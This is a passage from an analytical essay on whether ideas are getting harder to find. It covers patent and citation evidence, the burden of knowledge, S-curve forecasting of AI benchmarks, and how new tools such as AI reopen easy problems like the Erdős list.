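An article in Asterisk attributes the apparent decline in research productivity to the markets that bring inventions into use. If plant breeders kept developing better seeds but farmers did not buy them, crop yields would stagnate and the breeders would wrongly appear to have run out of ideas. The article cites research showing that less productive US companies have gained market share from more productive ones.

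Failure to sell good inventions explains falling research productivity better in the economy as a whole than in the chip industry. Denser chips reached the market about every two years, so a failure to sell them cannot explain why the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to produce them.

The argument from patents also depends on a patent representing about as large an idea now as it did in the 1970s. The longer history gives reason to doubt this. If patents counted ideas reliably, the flat patenting that Kortum set out to explain would mean that ideas became much harder to find for four decades, then stopped getting harder to find or even became easier. It seems at least as likely that companies changed what they choose to patent, or that the law changed what they can patent.

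Fort and colleagues test whether trivial patents explain the rise in patenting by looking separately at breakthrough patents, which researchers identify by their wording. According to Asterisk, companies produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Fort and colleagues also report little evidence of a decline across all companies in high-quality patenting. Both findings make trivial patents a less likely explanation. However, a patent can influence the wording of many later ones without raising output much.

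When a company receives a patent, the change in its share price can be used to estimate how much investors think the patent is worth. By this measure, the value of the average patent has fallen. Asterisk takes this as further evidence that markets reward good inventions less, but it could equally mean that the inventions are less useful.

Patents are good evidence that companies still have new things to invent, but much weaker evidence that each invention is worth as much as before. From data on the same decades, a value model trained to predict patents could learn that research had become more productive, while one trained to predict economic growth would learn that it had become less productive.

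### The dispute over disruptive science

Another way to look for depletion is to check whether new work still replaces old work. The *CD index* (for consolidation and disruption) tries to measure this from citations. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its references, because it seems to have made the earlier work unnecessary. It counts as consolidating if later papers cite both.

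Suppose 20 later papers cite a given paper, its references or both. Six cite only the paper, four cite both and ten cite only the references. The six count as +1 each, the four as −1 and the ten as 0, so the index is (6 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.1. The index can range from −1 to 1.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that average scores in that study fell by around 90%, to values close to zero.

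Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in August 2026 that faulty records had produced most of the decline. A paper with no listed references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because there are no references for later papers to cite. The Economist reports that about 970,000 papers in the original analysis scored 1, mostly for this reason. When the critics checked a random sample of 100 such papers, 93 had references that the database had missed. These errors were more common in older records, so early papers looked more disruptive than they were. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, correcting the errors removes nearly all of the decline. The critics conclude only that the 2023 study cannot show that science has become less disruptive, not that it has become more so.

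Park and colleagues responded by rerunning the analysis with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model, and still found statistically significant declines for both papers and patents. With millions of papers, even a trivial decline would be significant, so the size of the decline is more informative. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the decline equals the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. It also reports that one in five works in the critics' sample were items such as obituaries and book reviews, which would naturally have no references.

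Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the original study relied partly on a commercial database that its authors were not allowed to share. In *Meta Morsels 3* (October 2026), Curry still considered the dispute unresolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 other studies, the large majority of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its five authors, and many of the studies rely on similar citation data, so they are not 105 independent confirmations. The most useful studies don't use citations. They find declines in the text of patents, in how often new companies displace old ones, and in how much new car models differ from earlier ones. Fetal surgery and AI research after 2014 are among the exceptions.

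The average paper can become less disruptive without the number of breakthroughs falling. One study of 41 million papers found that the share with a disruptive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. For a value model that scores proposals one at a time, the share matters more than the number. A model trained on papers from 1965 would predict disruptive work at more than twice the rate at which it occurred in 2020.

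## The burden of knowledge

Research productivity can fall even when good ideas are as plentiful as ever, if people have to study for longer before they can reach them. The *burden of knowledge* is the growing amount a researcher must learn before being able to add something new. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, built a model of technological progress around it. (Charles Jones, who modeled ideas as recipes, is a different economist.)

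### More to learn in a working life

Knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next, but each newcomer starts with none of it. A newcomer therefore has to choose how long to study and how much of the field to cover. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, relates the two choices with a simple equation:

training time = breadth of expertise × distance to the frontier

The distance to the frontier is the amount of study needed to reach the limits of current knowledge in one topic. This distance grows as discoveries accumulate, so newcomers must study longer, cover fewer topics, or both.

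A year of study replaces a year of research but makes all later years more productive. For someone with 30 working years left and constant ability, another year of study is worthwhile only if it raises yearly output by more than about 3%. If people are most inventive when young, it has to raise output by more than that. When there is more to learn, more years of study are worthwhile, so careers start later. People also specialize, so projects that need a wide range of knowledge need teams.

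Suppose that every project in a field draws on four topics, and each topic takes a year to learn. Someone who begins studying at 22 and retires at 62 has 36 years for research and, at one project a year, finishes 36 projects. Two generations later, each topic takes three years to learn. Newcomers now spend six years learning two topics and work in pairs to cover all four. If a pair still finishes one project a year, it completes 34 in a career, or 17 per person. Output per researcher has fallen by more than half, although there are as many good projects as before.

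Most of that loss comes from assuming that two people work no faster than one. If the pair could finish two projects a year, each person's share would be 34, almost as many as before. Specialists can also use each other's products without learning each other's fields, as biologists do when they buy electron microscopes. Larger teams and narrower careers are therefore signs that there is more to learn, but they can't be used to measure how much research slows down as a result.

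### Later starts, narrower careers and larger teams

Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. This was partly because the population aged, so there were more 50-year-olds to make discoveries. After adjusting for this with US census data, Jones estimated that innovators began their active careers at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the late start by producing more in later life.

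The pattern extends to ordinary inventors. In US patents from 1975 to 2000, the age at first patent rose by about a year and a half, a rate of six years per century. Inventors also became less likely to switch technological areas between patents, and teams grew by more than 10% per decade. If people train for longer and still have narrower expertise, the equation implies that the distance to the frontier has grown.

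Research teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering over the second half of the twentieth century, according to earlier research cited in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013). In mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of work done in teams rose from 19% to 57%.

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the fewer citations their papers received and the less likely those papers were to rank among the most cited 5%. The study measured how far each of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents departed from its authors' earlier work (Nature Asia, 2025). Research on COVID-19 had a high impact overall, but less when its authors came from distant fields. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the study, showed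 in a talk that the penalty for changing fields became steeper between the 1970s and the 2010s (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026).

Jones estimates that later starts reduced an innovator's lifetime potential by 30% over the twentieth century. Over the same period, a typical research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell by about 70%, and Jones attributes nearly half of that fall to later starts. That share is generous, because later starts alone would have left that contribution at 70% of its original level, and other causes must then have cut it by more than half to bring it down to 30%. Later starts also lower output per lifetime more clearly than output per dollar of research spending, because much of the extra time goes into study that research budgets may not cover. However, the 30% estimate leaves out any loss from narrower expertise.

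### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

These trends could have other causes. Cheaper communication makes collaboration easier, and expensive equipment can make it necessary. A better test would be a sudden increase in knowledge in some fields but not others, and the collapse of the Soviet Union came close to providing one.

The Soviet government had restricted its mathematicians' travel and foreign publications, and few Western researchers read Russian, so the large body of work that became available in the West around 1990 was unfamiliar. It was much richer in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, than in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis.

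Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been most prominent with the three where they had been least prominent. They used 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010 and excluded every paper with a Soviet author, since the end of travel restrictions would have increased collaboration with Soviet mathematicians anyway. The average number of authors per paper rose in both groups:

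| Subfields | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest Soviet presence | 1.34 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Weakest Soviet presence | 1.26 | 1.55 | 0.29 |

After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, Agrawal and colleagues estimate the additional growth in team size at 8%. The gap between the groups had been stable for two decades before 1990, then widened slowly and became statistically significant only after about eight years.

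Mathematicians in the subfields with a strong Soviet presence also became more specialized. The number of topics they published in over five years fell by 7% relative to the other group, but by only 1% when the comparison followed the same people over time. Most of the narrowing therefore came from changes in who was publishing, which fits a model in which newcomers choose how broadly to train.

Competition could also explain the growth in teams, because Soviet mathematicians emigrated as well as their ideas. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive, and that some moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. Mathematicians under such pressure might seek collaborators or specialize. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled, and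 found the same growth in teams. This makes competition less likely to be the whole explanation, although mathematicians do compete for jobs internationally. However, the estimated effect is no longer statistically significant when all 33 subfields are ranked by Soviet strength.

The test supports the claim that new knowledge leads to larger teams and more specialization. It does not show that having more to learn made mathematicians less productive, and new knowledge can also help them. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, for example, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

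### Shortcuts and gatekeepers

One objection is that a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. This seems to have happened in physics during the development of quantum mechanics. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) estimates that the share of prize-winning physics done by people aged 40 or under rose from about 60% at the start of the 20th century to a peak of 78% in 1934. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism, then developed matrix mechanics at 23. Leading physics papers in this period also cited unusually recent work, which suggests that older knowledge mattered less.

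The effect did not last, and by 2000 only 19% of prize-winning physics came from people aged 40 or under. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable shift toward younger researchers. New theories can therefore shorten the time it takes to reach the frontier, but they have not done so often enough to stop it from growing overall. The young physicists of the 1920s may also have benefited from having new problems to work on, so we can't tell from their success how much of their advantage came from having less to learn.

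Better teaching could also shorten training. Chandar argues in *Learning is Augmentation* that people have acquired more skills mostly by spending longer in school, and have had less success in learning faster. Any improvements in teaching during the century were not enough to keep careers from starting later, though future improvements might be.

Credential rules are harder to dismiss as a reason careers start later. Universities and funders may demand longer qualifications even if there is no more to learn. Jones examined future Nobel laureates who were between degrees when a world war broke out. They completed their doctorates about two years late, and those interrupted by the Second World War also made their major discoveries two to three years late. Jones takes this as evidence that scientists cannot skip training, but a rule requiring a doctorate could cause the same delay.

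The patent data are better evidence against this objection, because nobody needs a degree to apply for a patent, although a company may require one before hiring an inventor. The Soviet test also helps, because a general tightening of credential rules would not have had a larger effect in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong.

Gatekeeping probably explains some of the difficulty of changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who switch fields are at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions, before they have reputations to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. However, switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate, so admissions committees may have had some reason for caution.

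### What AI models do not have to relearn

Every human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning. An AI model can absorb much of the literature during training, and its developer can then run many copies without teaching each one. Jones (2025) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI could overcome the limits of narrow human expertise by pooling knowledge from many fields. One example is GNoME, a specialized AI system from Google DeepMind. In his 2026 talk, Jones said it had proposed about ten times as many stable materials as researchers already knew.

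Jones's 2025 model separates two influences on the rate of progress: whether past discoveries have made the next one harder, and how much researchers and machines accomplish at each research task. A scarcity of ideas falls under the first, while the time people spend learning falls under the second because it limits what they can do. Historical estimates of depletion usually combine the two. The estimate for the US economy (β = 3.4), for example, includes any effect of longer training. If AI models avoid that effect, forecasts based on these estimates will understate their prospects.

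The correction appears modest on the available numbers. A 30% loss over a century is about 0.4% a year, compared with the 5.3% yearly fall in research productivity for the US economy. Removing the whole loss would lower β from 3.4 to about 3.2. The correction would be larger if narrow expertise has also made researchers much less productive, but the evidence on teams and specialization does not establish how much less. Even an AI model that has read everything can face a field with few easy discoveries left.

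The correction could matter more for particular research directions, such as projects that combine distant fields. A value model trained on past papers might learn that these projects tend to produce disappointing results. If the results were disappointing because the researchers were new to one of the fields, the pattern would not apply to an AI researcher that has expertise in both. Including the researchers' experience in the training records could help the value model distinguish bad ideas from good ideas carried out by inexperienced researchers.

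Researchers can't learn everything they need from the literature. Papers often leave out practical skills, such as how to keep a delicate cell culture alive or recognize a faulty instrument, and many failed attempts are never published. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI can reduce the burden of processing information but can also filter out details that later prove valuable. In the model, AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but at intermediate levels, faster AI progress can slow innovation.

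Experiments are another limit. Suppose a project consists of two tasks, learning and experimentation, that each take a year. Even if AI reduces the learning time to zero, the experiments still take a year, so research only doubles in speed. Jones told the San Francisco Fed audience that evidence from science and invention fits this kind of bottleneck. If learning and other tasks that AI can do instantly took 90% of the time, research would speed up tenfold.

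The gain should therefore vary widely between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will bring a larger speedup in mathematics and computer science, which can advance through reasoning or simulation, than in particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. A forecast based on human research is likely to underestimate AI most in fields where people spend many years learning and relatively little time waiting for results.

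## S-shaped progress within one research direction

Some research directions have a limit. For example, a household that seals the gaps around its windows can never save more than the cost of the heat that was escaping through them. Progress toward such a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as little remains to gain. The level at which the curve flattens is the direction's *ceiling*. Knowing the ceiling would make it possible to tell how much progress remains, but early results contain almost no information about it.

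### The logistic curve

The most common S-shaped curve is the *logistic curve*:

level at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, the time at which progress reaches half the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe such curves as growth that feeds on itself until something damps it. For the logistic curve, the damping is simple:

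growth rate = *r* × (1 − level/*K*)

At first the level is tiny compared with the ceiling, so the growth rate is close to *r* and progress looks exponential. The growth rate halves by the midpoint, but absolute gains keep growing until then and shrink afterward. If a value model were trained on the years before the midpoint, its training data would therefore contain only rising payoffs.

The table shows two logistic curves with a speed of 1.

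| Time | Ceiling 10, midpoint 5 | Ceiling 100, midpoint 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 67 |

At time 2 the curves are almost the same, although one has a ceiling ten times as high. Far below the ceiling, the formula reduces to

level ≈ *K*e^(−*r**t*₀) × e^(*r**t*)

Early data are enough to estimate the speed *r* and the combined quantity *K*e^(−*r**t*₀), which is about 0.07 for both curves, but not the ceiling *K* and the midpoint *t*₀ separately. At this speed, a curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 2.3 time units later starts almost the same way, as does one with a ceiling a hundred times higher and a midpoint 4.6 units later.

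With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to find all three parameters. But at time 2 the growth rates of the two curves differ by only about 4%, so small measurement errors hide the difference. Adding data from the middle of the curve may not be enough either. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings using simulated early and middle data.

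Real progress also need not follow a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Nobody could work out the ceiling from data collected before that point, however accurate the data were.

Fitting an S-curve to early data tends to produce a ceiling that is too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, and that noisier data make this worse. According to Sandberg and colleagues, early estimates of the ceiling drift toward twice the current level. This happens when a program places the midpoint of a logistic curve at the present, because the curve is then at half its ceiling. They suggest treating these estimates as lower bounds.

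Forecasts of world oil production went wrong in a similar way. Forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to believe that oil reserves were finite, yet for decades they predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising.

Knowledge from outside the data can help estimate a curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements from before the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the curve's speed as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. This is weak evidence that outside knowledge helps, because they had restricted the ceiling to between 0 and 2, and guessing the middle of that range would have been right without any data. The history of similar directions that have already leveled off is a more promising source of such knowledge, if there are enough of them and they really are similar.

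### A benchmark has a built-in ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so no score can exceed 100%. Fitting an S-curve to benchmark scores therefore means estimating only the curve's speed and midpoint. A field of research has no such known limit, because nobody knows what "100% of mathematics" would be or how far away it is.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines, have risen quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools such as web search, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A logistic curve through those two scores, with a ceiling of 100%, gives about 48% for April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher that month, reaching 64.7% with tools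 and 56.8% without them, according to a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Knowing the ceiling rules out the largest errors but does not guarantee that progress follows a logistic curve.

The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, because a perfect model would lose points wherever the answer key is wrong. The *Humanity's Last Exam* paper cites a July 2025 finding that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

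*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in November 2024 the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira also report that the best score on MLE-bench, which tests research skills through machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% to 64% in 16 months.

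Most forecasters expected slower progress. Todd, more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. In a review of 18 months of AI forecasts, Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that the public and forecasters with strong track records had underestimated it even more. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found that January 2026 software forecasts for the whole year looked much too conservative with ten months left. A low score is easy to misread as a sign of slow progress. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 2% to 50% takes only as long as going from 50% to 98%.

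When scores on a test level off near 100%, the test has run out of problems the models cannot solve, but the models may still be improving. METR's *time horizon* has no built-in ceiling, because it measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It is still limited by the tasks available, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

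### How successive curves add up

A field can keep advancing while every direction in it levels off. Suppose each new method adds a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 and a speed of 1, and a new curve reaches its midpoint every three time units. Progress from each curve starts near zero, peaks at 2.5 per time unit and falls back to near zero. Once several curves are under way, total progress stays between 3.2 and 3.5 per time unit, so cumulative progress looks like a straight line on a graph. Three time units after its midpoint, a curve has reached 9.5 out of 10, but newer curves keep the total rising at about the same rate.

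If each ceiling is instead ten times as high as the last, the total grows roughly exponentially. Either way, progress continues only as long as new methods or instruments keep starting new curves.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes the airspeed record as an example, with three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. When propeller aircraft leveled off, an engineer would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft in general could not get much faster. The record eventually leveled off at about 3,500 km/h, partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Slowing progress in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the whole field is slowing, unless there is also reason to think that no new direction will take over.

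*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves that when overall capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints, each curve adds the same amount to the growth rate well before its midpoint and almost nothing well after it. With five curves of speed 1, the growth rate starts at about 5, falls by about 1 as each midpoint passes, and is near zero after the last, so progress can look exponential for a long time while its growth rate is falling.

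This theorem's final plateau follows from fixing the number of curves in advance. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast of a plateau assumes no further breakthrough as large as *reasoning*, the training of models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

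### Predicted plateaus that AI overtook

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's midpoint was June 6, 2025, which would mean the fastest progress was already over. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that was close to the fitted value, the curve's ceiling was less than five hours.

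On the error measure Ge and colleagues used, their logistic curve did far better than METR's exponential one (27 against 340). But they chose their curve to minimize that error, while METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the time horizons. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

The next model released after their analysis beat the forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten. The fitted curve's midpoint was close to the end of the data, a flaw that Sandberg and colleagues describe. METR does not fit logistic curves to its data for a similar reason. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data up to May 2026 and did not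 dispute that growth was still exponential.

The more complex version of the forecast multiplies one curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It is harder to judge because it stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and levels off only afterward, when time horizons were already approaching the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The FrontierMath scores from September show no sign of a plateau in mathematics.

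The plateau forecast failed, but that does not prove that growth will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, tried several curve shapes, including one with a ceiling, and found little reason in the data to prefer any of them. The curve's shape also depends on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

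Earlier predictions about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, also failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2022 claim that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns, and conclude that AI has so far progressed past every predicted plateau. They also cite a projection that developers will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The projection could still prove correct, but running out of text would stop progress only if developers found no other way to improve models.

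A list of failed predictions is good evidence that "every exponential must end" is a poor guide to when one will end, though such a list can be misleading because people who collect failed predictions are looking for failures. For a trend whose causes are completely unknown, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming an even chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has. After seven years of growth, this gives a 22% chance (2 ÷ 9) that the trend ends within two more years. The rule at least avoids assuming by default that the trend is turning now, but anyone who knows something about the causes should be able to make a better estimate.

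### Do nouns measure ideas?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for a ceiling in a whole field by counting nouns. They collected 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 that had abstracts in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research.

Each distinct noun in a title or abstract stands for an idea. A noun is *stable* in a given year if it appears in at least 10 papers that year and at least 10 the next. An idea is born when its noun first becomes stable and dies after three consecutive years in which the noun is not stable, though it can later revive. An idea is active in a given year if it has been born and is not currently dead.

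The share of new ideas rose sharply after two breakthroughs and then declined. The breakthroughs were AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and the Transformer, the 2017 network design that large language models are based on. Lu and colleagues fitted a separate logistic curve to the number of active ideas before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. They added a term that lets the number decline by a fixed percentage a year after growth ends.

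Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since 2022, when large language models took off, the number has started to bend downward before reaching a new ceiling. Lu and colleagues caution that this latest period is too short for a definite conclusion.

They argue that each breakthrough draws researchers toward itself and so depletes the variety of ideas that could lead to the next one. Attention did become more concentrated. Inequality among keywords rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025, on a scale from 0 (all keywords equally common) to almost 1 (one keyword dominates). More than half of researchers' moves between AI, systems and theory were into AI.

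The fitted ceilings deserve little confidence. Each curve has six adjustable parameters, and there are only about six yearly counts from 2012 to 2017. A curve that flexible can fit almost any rise and fall, so a good fit does not show that the field had a ceiling.

The threshold of 10 papers creates another problem, because it stays fixed while the field grows. A noun that appears in one of every 20,000 papers appears in 5 papers in a year with 100,000 papers and in 20 in a year with 400,000. It would count as a newborn idea in the larger field even though its share of papers had not changed. Some of the growth in active ideas may therefore come only from growth in the number of papers. The fixed threshold cannot explain the falls unless the number of papers with abstracts in the catalog also fell.

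The end of the record is unreliable for a different reason. Lu and colleagues used a December 2025 copy of the catalog, so they could not check whether any noun from 2025 remained in use the next year. Nouns from 2024 had to appear in 10 papers from 2025, but the catalog probably did not yet include all of that year's papers. Missing papers would make new ideas look scarcer than they were, and could account for some of the latest downturn.

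Nouns can also miss new ideas that are named with existing words, such as "attention" and "transformer" in language models. Lu and colleagues got similar results using phrases instead of single nouns, and phrases should catch some of these ideas. But the phrases came from the same papers, so this check does not address the fixed threshold or the incomplete final years.

Lu and colleagues' own comparison with structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, shows why a count of new ideas is a poor measure of a discovery's value. New ideas surged in the 2010s with the maturing of cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules. The surge was much weaker after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, although both advances led to Nobel Prizes. Lu and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold produced new concepts mainly among computational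 specialists and otherwise revived work on old problems. If so, the count measures how widely new vocabulary spreads, which can be quite different from how much a discovery achieves.

The evidence for concentration is stronger than the evidence for exhaustion. To support their conclusion, Lu and colleagues would need to show that breakthroughs come later or achieve less when fields have less variety. In their data, variety fell after AlexNet, before another breakthrough raised the ceiling further. A value model trained to predict the number of active nouns would have given computer science lower scores after 2022, just as AI models began to solve research-level mathematics problems.

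## How new instruments and methods open up easy problems again

A new tool can make a depleted field productive again by lowering the cost of answering a whole class of questions. Suppose a laboratory can spend up to $10,000 on a problem and has solved every known problem within that budget, so it now solves only the two affordable ones that people think up each year. Another 30 known problems would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 each. A new instrument then cuts these costs to a tenth, which brings all 30 within the budget. If the laboratory solves ten of them a year on top of the usual two, its output rises from two problems a year to 12 for three years, then returns to two.

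How long the new supply of easy problems lasts depends on how many problems were slightly too hard before the new instrument and how quickly researchers solve them. The supply lasts longer if the instrument, or the answers it makes possible, also leads to new questions.

### Two bursts of new elements

The search for chemical elements went through this cycle more than once. In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier suspected that substances such as lime and magnesia contained undiscovered metals, but chemists could not extract them. Alessandro Volta announced the electric battery in 1800. In October 1807 Humphry Davy used a powerful battery to extract potassium from potash and, a few days later, sodium from caustic soda. By the end of 1808 he had also isolated magnesium, calcium, strontium and barium, for a total of six new metals in little over a year. After that, chemists using batteries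 isolated new elements much more slowly, and they obtained the most famous of these, fluorine, only in 1886.

Potassium then became a tool itself, because it is reactive enough to separate other elements from their compounds. Chemists used it to isolate boron in 1808, silicon in 1824 and beryllium in 1828.

After discovering ruthenium in 1844, chemists found no new element for 16 years. Then Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff started using a spectroscope, which splits the light from a flame into colored lines. Each element has its own pattern of lines, so an unfamiliar pattern can reveal a new element even when a sample contains only a trace of it. Bunsen and Kirchhoff found cesium in 1860 and rubidium in 1861, and other chemists found thallium in 1861 and indium in 1863. The next element discovered on Earth was gallium, 12 years later.

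Batteries let chemists isolate elements that were bound too tightly for earlier methods, and spectroscopes let them detect elements that had been too scarce to notice. A chemist in 1859 who extrapolated from the previous 15 years would have expected no new elements, while one in 1863 who extrapolated from the previous four would have expected one a year. Both forecasts would have been badly wrong within a few years.

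### How often do new tools lead to discoveries?

Tools have played a part in many major discoveries. In the 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions in 500 years that began with new tools, and seven that began with new concepts. In 2024 Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, examined major discoveries, including all those that had won Nobel Prizes in science, and concluded in *Redefining the scientific method* that every one had required sophisticated methods or instruments.

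Neither count can be used to estimate how likely a new tool is to revive a field, because both start from successes. If researchers invent 100 instruments and 20 of them each lead to a major discovery, someone who studies only the discoveries will find a new instrument behind all 20 and miss the other 80 instruments. Unsuccessful research also uses sophisticated instruments, so finding them behind every success does little to explain what sets the successes apart. The examples of batteries and spectroscopes have the same problem, since people remember them partly because they worked.

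A fairer study would list new tools as they appeared, before anyone knew which would succeed, and count the discoveries that followed each one. It would also have to measure how many easy problems each tool opened up, which seems to vary widely between tools such as AlphaFold and cryo-electron microscopy.

### AI and the backlog of mathematics problems

AI is a tool of this kind for mathematics, and its successes and failures on one set of problems are fairly well recorded. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of questions in more than 1,000 papers and many letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 of the listed problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions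 were years old.

AI models then began to work through the list. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported trying its Gemini models on 700 open problems. The models solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 and put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per problem attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much.

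These problems were good early targets for several reasons. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been easier for language models than other areas of mathematics. They also vary widely in difficulty, so even a weak model could solve a few. And the forgotten solutions suggest that some problems had stayed on the list because they were neglected, not because they were hard.

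The largest batch of results came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The papers solve or make progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt.

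*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of the 372 results, or about 234 problems, as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. About 42% of the results have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research at this level. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly refuting false conjectures with single examples.

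The success rate on open problems rose from 0.6% in January to 2.5% in May and 9.3% in October. These figures don't form a proper trend, because the teams chose different problems and OpenAI counted partial progress. But even if only full solutions count, the October rate was 5.9%, about ten times the January rate.

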